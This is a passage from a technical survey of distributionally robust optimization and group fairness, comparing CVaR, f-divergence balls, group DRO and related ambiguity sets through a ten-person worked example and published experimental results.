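| Errors in A | Errors in B | Error rate | CVaR at 0.5 | Worst-group error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 40% | 80% | 43% |

The first two classifiers have the same score under every law-invariant measure, although the second is wrong about everyone in B. The third makes one more error than the second, so no law-invariant coherent measure can rate it as better, even though its worst-group error rate is much lower.

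The CVaR column uses a formula from *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), which gives CVaR as the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. Under this formula, the smallest law-invariant bound is almost useless for very small groups. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so when α is set to that group's share of the data, any 56 training errors bring CVaR to 1, even if only one of them is in the group and the group's error rate is 1.8%.

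Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this criterion collapse and shows that it extends beyond worst-case objectives. Minimizing the error rate also minimizes any quantile and the entropic risk of the 0–1 loss. Criteria that are not monotone, such as the variantile, behave differently. The variantile is a version of the variance that weights deviations above and below a reference point differently. A classifier that is always wrong has no variation in its losses, so minimizing the variantile can select the classifier with the most errors, depending on the error rates available.

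### From errors to training losses

Classifiers are rarely trained directly on the 0–1 loss, because small changes to the parameters usually leave the number of errors unchanged and so don't show which way to adjust them. Training instead uses a smoother surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, which also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues' Theorems 2 and 3 concern these surrogate losses.

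Theorem 2 assumes that the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any measurable function as its model. The function f that defines the divergence must be differentiable, which excludes CVaR. The surrogate loss must treat the labels symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing its average leads to the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. Under these assumptions, any model that minimizes the adversarial risk makes the same predictions as the Bayes optimal classifier for the training distribution, except possibly on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight. At least one minimizer agrees with it on those inputs too. With a KL ball there are no exceptions, because every input keeps some weight.

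The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that 60% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, but the robust model predicts that they are healthy. The adversary must then have given the healthy patients a larger weight than the ill ones, or the model would have predicted the disease. If the adversary moves a little weight from the healthy patients to the ill ones, the two weights become more equal, so by the convexity of f the new distribution is still in the ball. The expected loss also rises, because the model predicts the wrong label for the ill patients and so has a larger loss on them. This contradicts the assumption that the adversary's original weights were the worst possible. The argument works because the adversary can change the weights of the two labels separately for patients with identical symptoms.

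By Theorem 3, any stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A loss is steeper if its derivative equals the original loss's derivative times a factor that is never negative and never decreases as the original loss grows. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. The theorem applies to finite datasets and to any model class with suitable derivatives, including neural networks, as long as the model outputs a single number and the loss is differentiable.

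The factor is the adversary's weight. In an f-divergence ball, the worst-case weights never decrease as the loss increases, and people with equal losses can have equal weights. The weight is therefore a function of the loss alone, and multiplying the original loss's derivative by it gives the derivative of the steeper loss. For the chi-squared ball of radius 7/3 and the ten people, the steeper loss is proportional to the square of the amount by which the original loss exceeds 1.76. This threshold depends on the final model, so the theorem gives no shortcut for training.

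Group DRO doesn't fit this description, because its weights aren't always an increasing function of the loss. When group B has all the weight, the person with a loss of 3 has a weight of 10/3 and the person with a loss of 8 has a weight of 0.

For binary classification with a convex, calibrated loss that depends only on how strongly the model favours the correct label, Hu and colleagues show that the steeper loss is usually convex and calibrated too. The target of robust training is then still the best classifier for the training distribution, but training is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, however, the same loss is typically used for training and evaluation, so they conclude that a steeper loss can make the model more robust as measured by that loss, although outliers remain a risk.

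### Shifting only the shares of categories

Hu and colleagues attribute these results both to evaluating with the 0–1 loss and to an adversary that can choose a separate weight for every example. Their remedy restricts the adversary. The user divides the data into categories, and the adversary may change each category's share but not its composition. The categories can be class labels, finer types within a class (such as three types of flu), or times and places of data collection. Hu and colleagues call them latent categories, but expect the user to supply them for the training data.

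The possible distributions are the mixtures used in group DRO, with the additional condition that the shares stay within an f-divergence ball around their original values. For the chi-squared divergence and a moderate radius δ, the worst case is

mean + √(δ × variance between categories)

where the variance between categories is the average of (category mean − overall mean)², weighted by the categories' shares. The ten losses have a variance of 5.24, but only 0.84 of it lies between A and B. With a radius of 0.5, an adversary that can reweight individuals reaches 4.22, and one that can change only the shares of A and B reaches 3.25. At a radius of 7/3, the second adversary can give group B all the weight, and the result is the worst-group loss of 4. After the exchange of the 8 and the 5, the value at radius 0.5 rises from 3.25 to 3.71, so this measure is not law-invariant at the smaller radius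 either.

With the restriction, the worst case also no longer reduces to the error rate. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case error rate is 43% for the classifier with three errors in A and 62% for the classifier that errs on all of B. For linear models, Hu and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters approach the ideal ones at a rate of N^(−1/4) in the number of examples N. This is slower than the usual N^(−1/2), though they expect it may improve for particular divergences.

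On eight datasets, they compared average-loss training, training against an f-divergence ball and training against shifts in category shares. All the models were linear, the radius was 0.5, and each result is an average over 50 random splits of the data. In four of the datasets, they also merged classes so that each label contained several categories. For example, the model had to distinguish odd from even digits, with each digit treated as a category. The table shows some of the results for the KL divergence, in per cent. The worst-case error is the highest error rate that an adversary can produce by changing the categories' shares.

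| Dataset (categories) | Error: average-loss | Error: KL ball | Error: category shares | Worst-case error: average-loss | Worst-case error: KL ball | Worst-case error: category shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood (classes) | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult (classes) | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter (classes) | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
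| Satimage (classes) | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Satimage (finer) | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| MNIST digits (finer) | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Training against changes in category shares had the lowest worst-case error in 22 of 24 comparisons across both divergences. This is not very surprising, because the evaluation used the same categories, divergence and radius as the training. The results for the KL ball are more informative. Training against it gave a higher error rate than average-loss training in all twelve KL comparisons, and a higher worst-case error in nine of them.

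The KL ball achieved the lowest adversarial risk under the surrogate loss, as intended. But on four of the twelve tasks, its average loss and adversarial risk were both 0.69, which is log 2, the logistic loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. The adversary gains nothing by reweighting when every example has the same loss, so a model can get a good robust score by never being confident. On one of these tasks, the letters with finer categories, the error rate rose from 17.5% to 28.0%.

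### What escapes the collapse

Defenders of f-divergence balls can reply that real training doesn't meet the assumptions of Theorem 2. A linear model cannot represent every function, so it may have to lose accuracy on some examples to fit others, and changing the weights on the examples can move its decision boundary. Robust training helped in Duchi and Namkoong's simulation with a rotated boundary. In Hu and colleagues' own results, the KL ball lowered the worst-case error on the Blood and Letter datasets when the categories were classes. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore do not show that robust and ordinary training always produce the same classifier.

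Theorem 1 still applies when the model class is limited, however, because it covers any two classifiers, regardless of how they were trained. If classifiers are ultimately judged by their number of errors, no f-divergence ball can justify choosing the one with more errors. Holland also finds conditions in binary classification under which optimizing monotone criteria applied to a surrogate loss still yields classifiers that minimize the error rate.

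Theorem 1 does not apply to randomized classifiers. Zhai and colleagues choose at random among several classifiers, so each person's expected loss can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In their example, five classifiers each have an accuracy of 90%, and at most one is wrong on any example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1, but choosing among them at random reduces it to 0.2 without changing the average accuracy. For the ten people, a coin toss could choose between the classifier that errs on three members of A and the one that errs on all of B. Six people would then have an expected loss of 0.5, and CVaR at level 0.3 would fall from 1 to 0.5, but three people would still receive a wrong prediction whichever way the coin landed.

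Losses with more than two values also avoid the collapse. The ten-person example has five different loss values, and CVaR can prefer a model with a higher mean loss if its largest losses are smaller. But CVaR still ignores who bears the losses. Swapping the randomized classifier's expected losses between people leaves CVaR unchanged, and the same is true of surrogate losses and squared errors. The objection limits Hu and colleagues' conclusions about classification, but CVaR and the worst-group loss still differ for every kind of loss.

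### Distrust of the data and concern for people

Whether a measure should respond to such an exchange depends on the reason for using a worst case. Fröhlich and Williamson apply the same formalism to both robustness and fairness. In it, the reason may be distrust of the data distribution or a wish to distribute losses fairly among people.

They explain distrust of a distribution through the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where a person has to consider several possible distributions. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. A set of probabilities for the second urn can explain this, but a single probability can't, because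 red and black cannot both have a chance below one half. Someone who thinks the second urn may contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case, sees a 40% chance of winning with either colour.

A modeller with a dataset is in a slightly different position, since the data provide a single estimated distribution. Fröhlich and Williamson call replacing it with a set "hallucinated ambiguity", because the modeller introduces the ambiguity deliberately. If the modeller has no idea which records are unrepresentative, they have no reason to treat a loss of 8 in group A differently from a loss of 8 in group B, so law invariance is appropriate.

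A modeler may also trust some estimated distributions more than others. Shen and colleagues describe a portfolio manager with years of data on property insurance but only a short history for a stock. Even if the two losses have the same estimated distribution, the manager has good reason to consider the stock riskier. They propose requiring law invariance only for losses whose distribution is well established.

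Fröhlich and Williamson describe the fairness problem as one where a system should not discriminate between specified subgroups, and the people within each subgroup are "ethically fungible", or morally interchangeable. Exchanging losses within a group then makes no moral difference, but exchanging them between groups may, and the worst-group loss behaves the same way. They add that this is only one way to express fairness mathematically, and that the loss has to measure something relevant to fairness.

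Concern for people can also lead to a law-invariant measure. Li and colleagues connect their measure to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how well its worst-off group fares. If the worst-off are whoever has the largest losses, moving the loss of 8 from A to B makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Someone who believes that B's members have a particular claim to protection, for example because of past discrimination, will disagree. The disagreement would remain even with more data. If the modeller learned that P was exactly right, distrust of the data would no longer be a reason to use a worst case, but the mean loss in group B after the exchange would still be 5.

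## What lies between a few named groups and all possible ones?

In the ten-person example, group DRO lets the adversary choose a group but not its members, and CVaR ignores the group labels. Many modellers have some information about groups but no reliable labels. They may know each person's age and medical history but have no list of groups, or they may have a list of groups whose labels are partly wrong. Researchers have built ambiguity sets for both situations and for several others.

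### Averaging over an attribute first

Let Z be any attribute in the data, such as age, a set of medical measurements or the group label itself. The conditional loss E[loss | Z] is the mean loss among people who share a value of Z. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, put this conditional loss in place of each person's own loss and then take the worst case over subpopulations of at least a chosen size:

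CVaR_α( E[loss | Z] )

The weights still have a cap of 1/α, but people with the same Z must now also have the same weight.

If Z is the group label, everyone in A has a conditional loss of 2 and everyone in B has a conditional loss of 4. At α = 0.3 the worst-off three tenths are group B, and the result is 4, as in group DRO. The two methods agree for any losses if α is no larger than the smallest group's share. A group with share p can have a weight of at most 1/p, so a cap of 1/α then makes no difference. At α = 0.5 the cap matters, because the subpopulation must also include members of A who make up two tenths of the whole population. The worst case falls to (0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2)/0.5 = 3.2.

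If Z is the whole data point, no two people share a value, and the result is ordinary CVaR. Most attributes are in between. Suppose Z also divides A by age, into four younger people, each with a loss of 1, and three older people with losses of 1, 1 and 8. The older people have a mean loss of 3.33.

| Attribute Z | Worst case at α = 0.3 | Worst case at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | 4 | 3.2 |
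| Group label, with A divided by age | 4 | 3.73 |
| Whole data point | 5.67 | 4.2 |

The numbers never decrease from one row to the next, because any weights the adversary can choose with a coarser attribute are also available with a finer one.

Averaging over Z also separates people whom a model serves badly from people who were unlucky. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which the model predicts θX and the loss is the absolute error. In 85% of the data, X is positive and the outcome is X plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 15%, X is negative and the outcome is −X. With θ = 1, the first group has a mean loss of about 0.80, all from noise, and the second has a mean loss of 1. The worst 15% of individual losses average about 1.90, and three quarters of them are noisy points in the first group that no value of θ could predict. The worst 15% of conditional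 losses average about 1.16, and most of them belong to the second group. For the ten people, the equivalent question is whether anyone in A could have received the loss of 8 by chance or something in that person's record made it likely.

The difficulty is that nobody observes a conditional loss directly when each value of Z occurs only once. If several annotators can label the same input, one can average their labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues use the identity

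E[(E[loss | Z] − η)₊] = sup over h of E[h(Z)(loss − η)], with h between 0 and 1

whose right-hand side contains only observed losses. The function h gives the chance that a lottery selects a person, as in the lottery behind CVaR, except that the chance depends only on Z. If h could be any function, it would select exactly the people with losses above η, and the result would be ordinary CVaR again. They therefore restrict h to smooth functions, so that people with similar records have similar chances.

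This restriction makes the guarantee weak when there are many inputs. With d inputs and n examples, the bound on the excess loss shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where p is a setting that controls how loosely the method bounds the worst case. With p = 2 and five inputs, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues still observed low worst-case losses with many inputs in experiments on text similarity and on predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They suspect the bound is too pessimistic.

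The method also assumes that the outcome depends on Z in the same way in every subpopulation. In the reoffending task, the same type of crime may predict different outcomes for different racial groups if the data omit income or location. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to such cases, but the resulting bound is looser when the omitted variables have larger effects.

### Estimating the worst case for a trained model

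Li and colleagues avoid much of this cost because they only evaluate models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. On one part of the data, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from Z. Any machine-learning method will do.
2. On the rest, compute CVaR of the predicted losses.
3. Add a correction, which is the average amount by which actual losses exceed predicted ones among the people whom the regression places in the worst-off fraction α.
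4. Repeat with a different part held out each time, and average the results.

Suppose the regression predicts a loss of 1.8 for everyone in A and 3.5 for everyone in B. At α = 0.3, the second step gives 3.5. The actual mean loss in B is 4, so the correction is 0.5 and the final estimate is 4. Apart from a small error in the cutoff, the final estimate is the mean actual loss of the people the regression selects. It can therefore still be accurate when the regression gets the size of the losses wrong, as long as the regression ranks people correctly.

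If the regression ranks them badly, it selects a subpopulation that is not the worst one, and the estimate tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety check. Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their confidence intervals have the right coverage if the regression's error shrinks somewhat faster than n^(−1/3) and some technical conditions hold. They also give a finite-sample bound that depends on the complexity of Z only through the regression's error on new data, so Z can be an image or a passage of text, with a deep network as the regression.

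Li and colleagues' medical example concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. The data cover 4,788 patients, and the loss is the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. They then let Z include every recorded feature and compared linear regression, ridge regression and two more flexible methods. Linear regression did about as well as the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%, which is a reason to prefer the simplest model. But on the worst 5% of patients, all four methods had losses up to six times their average.

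The satellite-image example tests whether the measure helps to choose a model for future data. The task is to assign images to 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues compared four neural networks on images from before 2014, with Z containing information such as location, year and cloud cover. One network used CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Judged by average loss on the early images, the best choice was DenseNet IRM. Judged by the worst-case subpopulation, it was the CLIP model. They then tested all four on images from 2016 to 2018:

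| | Average loss, early images | Average loss, later images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images from Africa | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 5.61 | 31% |

The CLIP model was indeed the best on later images, most clearly in Africa. This is encouraging, but only four models were compared, in a single comparison, and CLIP already had a reputation for robustness. The later images also need not be a subpopulation of the earlier ones, so the worst case did not guarantee this result.

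### Risk measures over group losses

A modeller who does have named groups may still find the maximum too strict. If an algorithm generated the groups, for example, a few may be meaningless outliers with losses that no model can reduce. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, keep the groups' mean losses L_1, …, L_m but let the modeller choose the set 𝒬 of allowed group weights:

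min over θ of max over q in 𝒬 of q_1 L_1 + … + q_m L_m

| Allowed group weights | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Any weights that add up to 1 | The largest group mean, as in group DRO |
| No group has more than 1/k | The mean of the k largest group means |
| Any reordering of a fixed list of decreasing weights, and mixtures of these | A weighted average of the group means, ranked from largest to smallest |

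If each group is a single data point, the second row is CVaR at level k/m. Fairness research calls this case subpopulation fairness, and Soma and colleagues cite Williamson and Menon's 2019 paper, among others, for it. In the last row, very steep weights approximate a rule that first minimizes the largest group mean, then the second largest, and so on.

A single algorithm can cover both named groups and unlabelled data. At each step it draws a group using the current weights q, draws an example from that group and adjusts the model. It then raises the group's weight by an amount that depends on the loss divided by the group's probability, which compensates for groups that it rarely draws. Finally, it moves the weights back into 𝒬, which is the only step that differs between the versions. For group DRO with convex losses, the number of examples needed grows as m log m, as in Zhang and colleagues'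 method. A variant removes the logarithm, and Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this variant by more than a constant factor.

These sets treat all groups as equal in size. For the two groups in the example, the mildest choice of 𝒬 gives each a weight of one half and produces a loss of 3, although the average over the ten people is 2.6. Someone may want this when the groups are hospitals or languages. If the aim is to protect people regardless of how the modeller grouped them, it makes more sense to start from the groups' actual shares, as CVaR of the conditional loss does.

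Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, allow any reference shares and restrict the adversary in two ways. The group weights must stay within an f-divergence ball around the reference, and each group's weight is capped at 1/α times its reference share. Removing the cap leaves a ball over group shares, as with Hu and colleagues' categories, and removing the ball leaves CVaR over groups. With the actual shares of A and B as the reference and a chi-squared radius of 0.5, the worst-case loss under the ball alone is 3.25. Capping each group at twice its reference share lowers this to 3.2, while a cap of 2.5 times has no effect.

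Combining a cap with a chi-squared ball is more useful when each person is a separate group. A cap of 4 rules out any subpopulation below 25% at any sample size, which a chi-squared ball alone cannot do. For the ten people and a radius of 7/3, adding this cap reduces the worst case from 6.08 to 5.93.

Atbir and colleagues use these sets to prove PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the true risk of classifiers drawn from a distribution fitted to the data. Their training method minimizes such a bound directly, so it returns a model with a guarantee. They prove one bound for when there are fewer groups than examples and another for when each group has one example, because the first bound is useless there.

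### Sets around each group

All the sets over group losses so far assume that a group's composition will not change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, remove this assumption. Their set contains every mixture

Q = q_1 Q_1 + … + q_m Q_m

in which each Q_g lies within a distance ε_g of the group's own distribution P_g. With all the distances at zero, this is the set of group DRO.

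Suppose the inner sets are chi-squared balls of radius 0.5. The worst case rises from 2 to 3.73 within A and from 4 to 4.58 within B, so the overall worst case is 4.58. At radii above about 1.4, A's worst case exceeds B's because the adversary can concentrate weight on the person with a loss of 8. With no limit on the radius, the overall worst case is 8 regardless of the group labels.

Jo and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance instead, because an f-divergence ball can only reweight a small group's existing examples. They measure the distance between two images' representations just before the network's final layer, and forbid any change of label. Each group's radius is proportional to 1/√n_g, so a group with a quarter as many examples has twice the radius. During training, the algorithm shifts each example's representation by up to this radius in the direction that raises the loss, then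 updates the group weights as group DRO does.

To test the method, they changed the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In a dataset of coloured digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90°. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

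| | Group DRO, original data | Hierarchical set, original data | Group DRO, changed group | Hierarchical set, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

On the original data, the methods differ by about a point or less. The 12-point gain on the changed CelebA is large compared with the variation between runs, but group DRO's results on the digits varied by about 8 points between runs. Accuracy is higher on the changed Waterbirds because of label errors in the original data, where three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". After Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, both methods did better on the original version than on the changed one.

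In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) also place a Wasserstein ball around each group, but replace the fixed radius with a penalty for moving data points. They predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, and the test data had the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with average-loss training, 3% with a single Wasserstein ball around all the data, 56% with group DRO and 61% with a ball around each group.

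The large difference is between the methods that use group labels and those that don't. The further gain of five points is less certain, because the standard deviations over ten runs were about 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method. The best penalty was also the smallest one tested, and Konti and colleagues found that changing it made little difference. With such a small penalty, the number and size of the algorithm's steps probably limit the changes to the data more than the penalty does.

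### Unreliable group labels

A set of distributions around each group can also allow for errors in the group labels, such as when people hide their religion in a survey or a company guesses income from postcodes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, draw a total variation ball around each recorded group's distribution that is large enough to contain the true group's distribution. They use these balls to enforce fairness constraints, such as equal rates of positive predictions, but the balls bound each group's mean loss in the same way.

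The label error rate determines the radius. If the recorded group and the true group make up the same share of the population, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most the fraction of true members whose label is wrong, because the distributions differ only through mislabelled people. A modeller can estimate this fraction from a small dataset that contains both the recorded and true labels, even if it contains nothing else about the people.

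Suppose the label is wrong for one in three true members of B. The adversary may move a third of the recorded group's probability from the person with a loss of 3 to the person with a loss of 8. The worst case for B becomes (4 + 5 + 8)/3, or about 5.67, which is also CVaR at 0.3. In this example, labels with that error rate are no better than no labels. If the label is wrong for two in three, the worst case over the ball is (5 + 8 + 8)/3 = 7, which is higher than the mean loss of any three people. This is possible because the ball doesn't cap the weights, so the person with a loss of 8 can be counted twice.

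The second method of Wang and colleagues avoids double counting. It assigns each person a probability of belonging to each true group, and these probabilities must add up to 1. They may depend only on the recorded group, the true outcome and the model's prediction, and they must agree with the known error rates between every pair of groups. The method can therefore use information about the direction of the errors, such as survey respondents' tendency to favour one answer. The recorded and true groups can also be of different kinds, so country of residence can serve as a noisy record of the language spoken at home. In two case studies, both methods met the fairness criteria for the true groups on average, whereas treating the recorded labels as correct did not.

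### Classes of grouping functions

Sometimes a modeller can say what kind of group matters without listing the groups. Li and colleagues mention work by Michael Kearns and colleagues and by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who consider all the subgroups that a structured class of functions can define. Multicalibration, for example, requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every such subgroup, so that when a model gives some members of a subgroup a 30% risk, about 30% of them have the outcome. This requirement limits a model's errors in each subgroup separately and is not itself a worst-case loss, but the same class of functions can define an ambiguity set.

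Suppose the ten people, from youngest to oldest, have losses of 1, 1, 3, 1, 8, 1, 4, 1, 5 and 1. If the groups are all sets of at least three people defined by a single age limit, such as "the six oldest", the worst mean loss is 3.33. If a group may have both a lower and an upper age limit, the worst is 4.33, for the fifth to seventh youngest. If any three people can form a group, the worst is 5.67. The 3.33 is below the group DRO value of 4 because no single age limit picks out group B.

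The functions h in Duchi and colleagues' training method work the same way but allow partial membership. Restricting h to smooth functions excludes groups whose boundaries follow the noise in individual losses. A richer class of functions protects more groups but requires more data to distinguish a group the model serves badly from one whose losses are high by chance.

### Groups encoded as distances

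Group information can also enter through the distances that define a transport-based ball. Jo and colleagues, for example, treat points with different labels as infinitely far apart. The Gromov–Wasserstein construction in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* recovers group DRO at radius 0 when the groups are of equal size, and changing one distance turns it into CVaR. The adversary must choose n data points that, like the n reference points, are all at distance 1 from one another. For group DRO, points in different groups are at distance 2, so all n must come from the same group. If points in different groups are also at distance 1, the adversary can choose any n of the m data points, and the worst case is CVaR at level n/m.

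Groups A and B have seven and three members, so the theorem does not cover them, but the construction still shows how the distances affect the ball. With three reference points and all distances equal to 1, the ball contains all 120 trios, and the worst case is 5.67. Increasing the distance between the groups to 2 leaves only the 35 trios within A and the single trio in B. The worst trio in A has a mean loss of 3.33 and the trio in B has a mean loss of 4, so the worst case is 4, the same as for group DRO. The two match only by coincidence. If the loss of 8 were 12, the worst trio in A would have a mean of 4.67, but group DRO would still give 4, because the mean of A would be only 2.57. For unequal groups, the ball amounts to taking CVaR within each group and then the maximum over the groups, which is a hierarchical set.

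The modeller needs the labels to set the distances, so the result does not show that a transport-based ball can be used to discover groups. Increasing the radius also does not turn group DRO gradually into CVaR. At a radius of about 0.47, two of the three reference points can already move to the person with a loss of 8, giving that person two thirds of the weight, while CVaR at 0.3 never allows more than one third.

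### Partial law invariance

Shen and colleagues formalise some of these cases. The modeller chooses a family of events, such as every event that the attribute Z can describe. A measure is partially law-invariant if it gives the same number to any two assignments of losses that have the same distribution and depend only on events in the family. If the family contains all events, this is ordinary law invariance.

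Any loss is the sum of its conditional mean given Z and a remainder that averages zero at every value of Z. Shen and colleagues call a measure strongly partially law-invariant if rearranging the conditional means among the values of Z, with the remainder fixed, never changes the result. Their example is a law-invariant measure of the conditional mean, and CVaR of the conditional loss is one such measure. They also extend Kusuoka's theorem by showing that, under the same continuity condition, every coherent measure with the strong property is a worst case over weighted averages of CVaR values of the conditional mean, plus an adjustment that can depend on the remainder. In the measures of Li and colleagues, the adjustment is zero.

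Partial law invariance does not determine whether a measure responds to differences between values of Z or to differences among people who share a value. Shen and colleagues describe two partially law-invariant versions of the entropic risk measure. One takes the entropic risk of the conditional means, and the other averages the entropic risks within each value of Z. For the ten people, with Z as the group label and λ = 2, the first gives 2.83 and the second 4.36. The ordinary entropic risk is also 4.36 to two decimals, because most of the variation in this example is within group A.

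In their motivating example, Shen and colleagues trust the distribution of Z and consider changes in everything else, which is the reverse of what Duchi and colleagues do in the attribute method. If Z is the group label, Shen and colleagues' approach keeps the group shares at 70% and 30% but lets the composition of each group change.

The language is less helpful for a short list of named groups. The main theorems of Shen and colleagues assume that the chosen family of events is non-atomic, which is true for a continuous attribute like exact height but not for a label with two values. A loss that depends only on the label has one value for A and one for B. Because the groups' shares are unequal, two different losses of this kind never have the same distribution, so every measure is partially law-invariant, even one that depends only on group B's loss. If the shares were equal, the property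 would require that swapping the two groups' losses leave the measure unchanged. Wasserstein sets around a training sample don't fit either, because they include distributions that give probability to data points where the sample gives none.

Group DRO is law-invariant for a different family of events, those that are equally likely in every group. This follows from a result by Shen and colleagues, who prove that a measure that depends only on the distributions of losses under a given list of models is law-invariant for events independent of those models' weight functions. If a fair coin toss gives each person a loss of either 0 or 10, both groups have an expected loss of 5, so the worst-group loss is 5, whereas CVaR at 0.3 is 10. A modeller who uses group DRO therefore guards against differences between the groups but averages over every risk unrelated to them.

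## Can a set built without labels protect groups that exist?

Suppose the ten people's group labels are missing, and the modeller knows only that every group worth protecting makes up at least 30% of the population. The highest mean loss over a suitable set of distributions is still an upper limit on the mean loss in each of those groups. But the limit can be well above a group's actual loss, and changing the model to lower the limit may raise the group's loss.

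### A hidden group inside the set

A hidden group with a share of at least α lies in the CVaR envelope at level α, so CVaR bounds its mean loss. For a chi-squared ball, the cap of 1/α on the group's weights also limits their mean square:

E[r²] ≤ (1/α) × E[r] = 1/α

The group's chi-squared divergence from P, E[r²] − 1, is then at most 1/α − 1, so a ball of that radius contains every group with a share of at least α. No smaller ball does, because a group consisting of exactly a fraction α of the people has a divergence of exactly 1/α − 1. With α = 0.3, the radius is 7/3.

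*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses this containment argument to train models without demographic labels, but with a radius of (1/α − 1)². The proof assumes that no weight differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1, and squares that difference. The assumption fails for a group that contains more than half of the population, because people outside the group have a weight of 0, and the difference of 1 is larger than 1/α − 1. Group A has a divergence of 0.43 from P, but the formula gives it a radius of only 0.18. This does not affect the method, because it uses the share of the smallest group, which is at most one half when two or more groups divide up the population. The squared radius is then large enough, and usually much larger than necessary.

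The formula they minimize in training enlarges the ball again. It is the chi-squared dual with the constant √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), but their definition of the divergence gives √(1 + (1/α − 1)²). The extra 2 would be correct under Duchi and Namkoong's convention, which includes a factor of one half in the divergence.

| Smallest group, α | Sufficient radius, 1/α − 1 | Stated radius, (1/α − 1)² | Radius in the training formula |
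|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.33 | 5.44 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 162 |

All three radii give valid upper limits. However, a ball of radius 162 contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 0.6%, so a modeller who wants to protect only subpopulations with a share of at least 10% gets a far more cautious objective than they need.

### When the limit is loose

Hashimoto and colleagues expect the limit to be tight when everyone within a group has the same loss. If everyone in A had a loss of 2 and everyone in B had a loss of 4, CVaR at 0.3 and all of these balls would give exactly 4. They illustrate this with two clusters of points, one with 10% of the data. The model is a single location, and each point's loss is its distance from that location. Minimizing the average loss places the model in the larger cluster, while minimizing the worst-case loss over the chi-squared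 ball places it close to the midpoint, the fairest choice.

The limit is loosest when losses vary more within groups than between them, especially when a group with a low mean loss includes some people with very high losses, as in the ten-person example. The table shows how much of the total weight each adversary gives to group B, which makes up 30% of the population.

| Set | Worst-case loss | Weight on group B |
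|---|---|---|
| P alone | 2.6 | 30% |
| Groups A and B | 4 | 100% |
| CVaR at 0.3 | 5.67 | 67% |
| Chi-squared, radius 2.33 | 6.08 | 52% |
| KL, radius 1.20 | 6.72 | 22% |
| Chi-squared, radius 5.44 | 7.31 | 22% |
| Chi-squared, radius 10.9 | 8 | 0% |

The last three sets all contain group B, yet B gets less weight in their worst cases than in ordinary training. Most or all of the weight goes to the person in A with a loss of 8. Choosing a larger radius as a precaution can therefore take weight away from the group the modeller wants to protect.

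Lowering the limit may not help the group either. Suppose training reduces the loss of 8 to 1 and raises every loss in B to 5. CVaR at 0.3 falls from 5.67 to 5, the limits from all four balls in the table also fall to 5, and the population mean falls from 2.6 to 2.2. All these label-free measures improve, but the mean loss in B rises from 4 to 5. Only a limit below 4 would prove that B was better off.

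### Retraining when dissatisfied users leave

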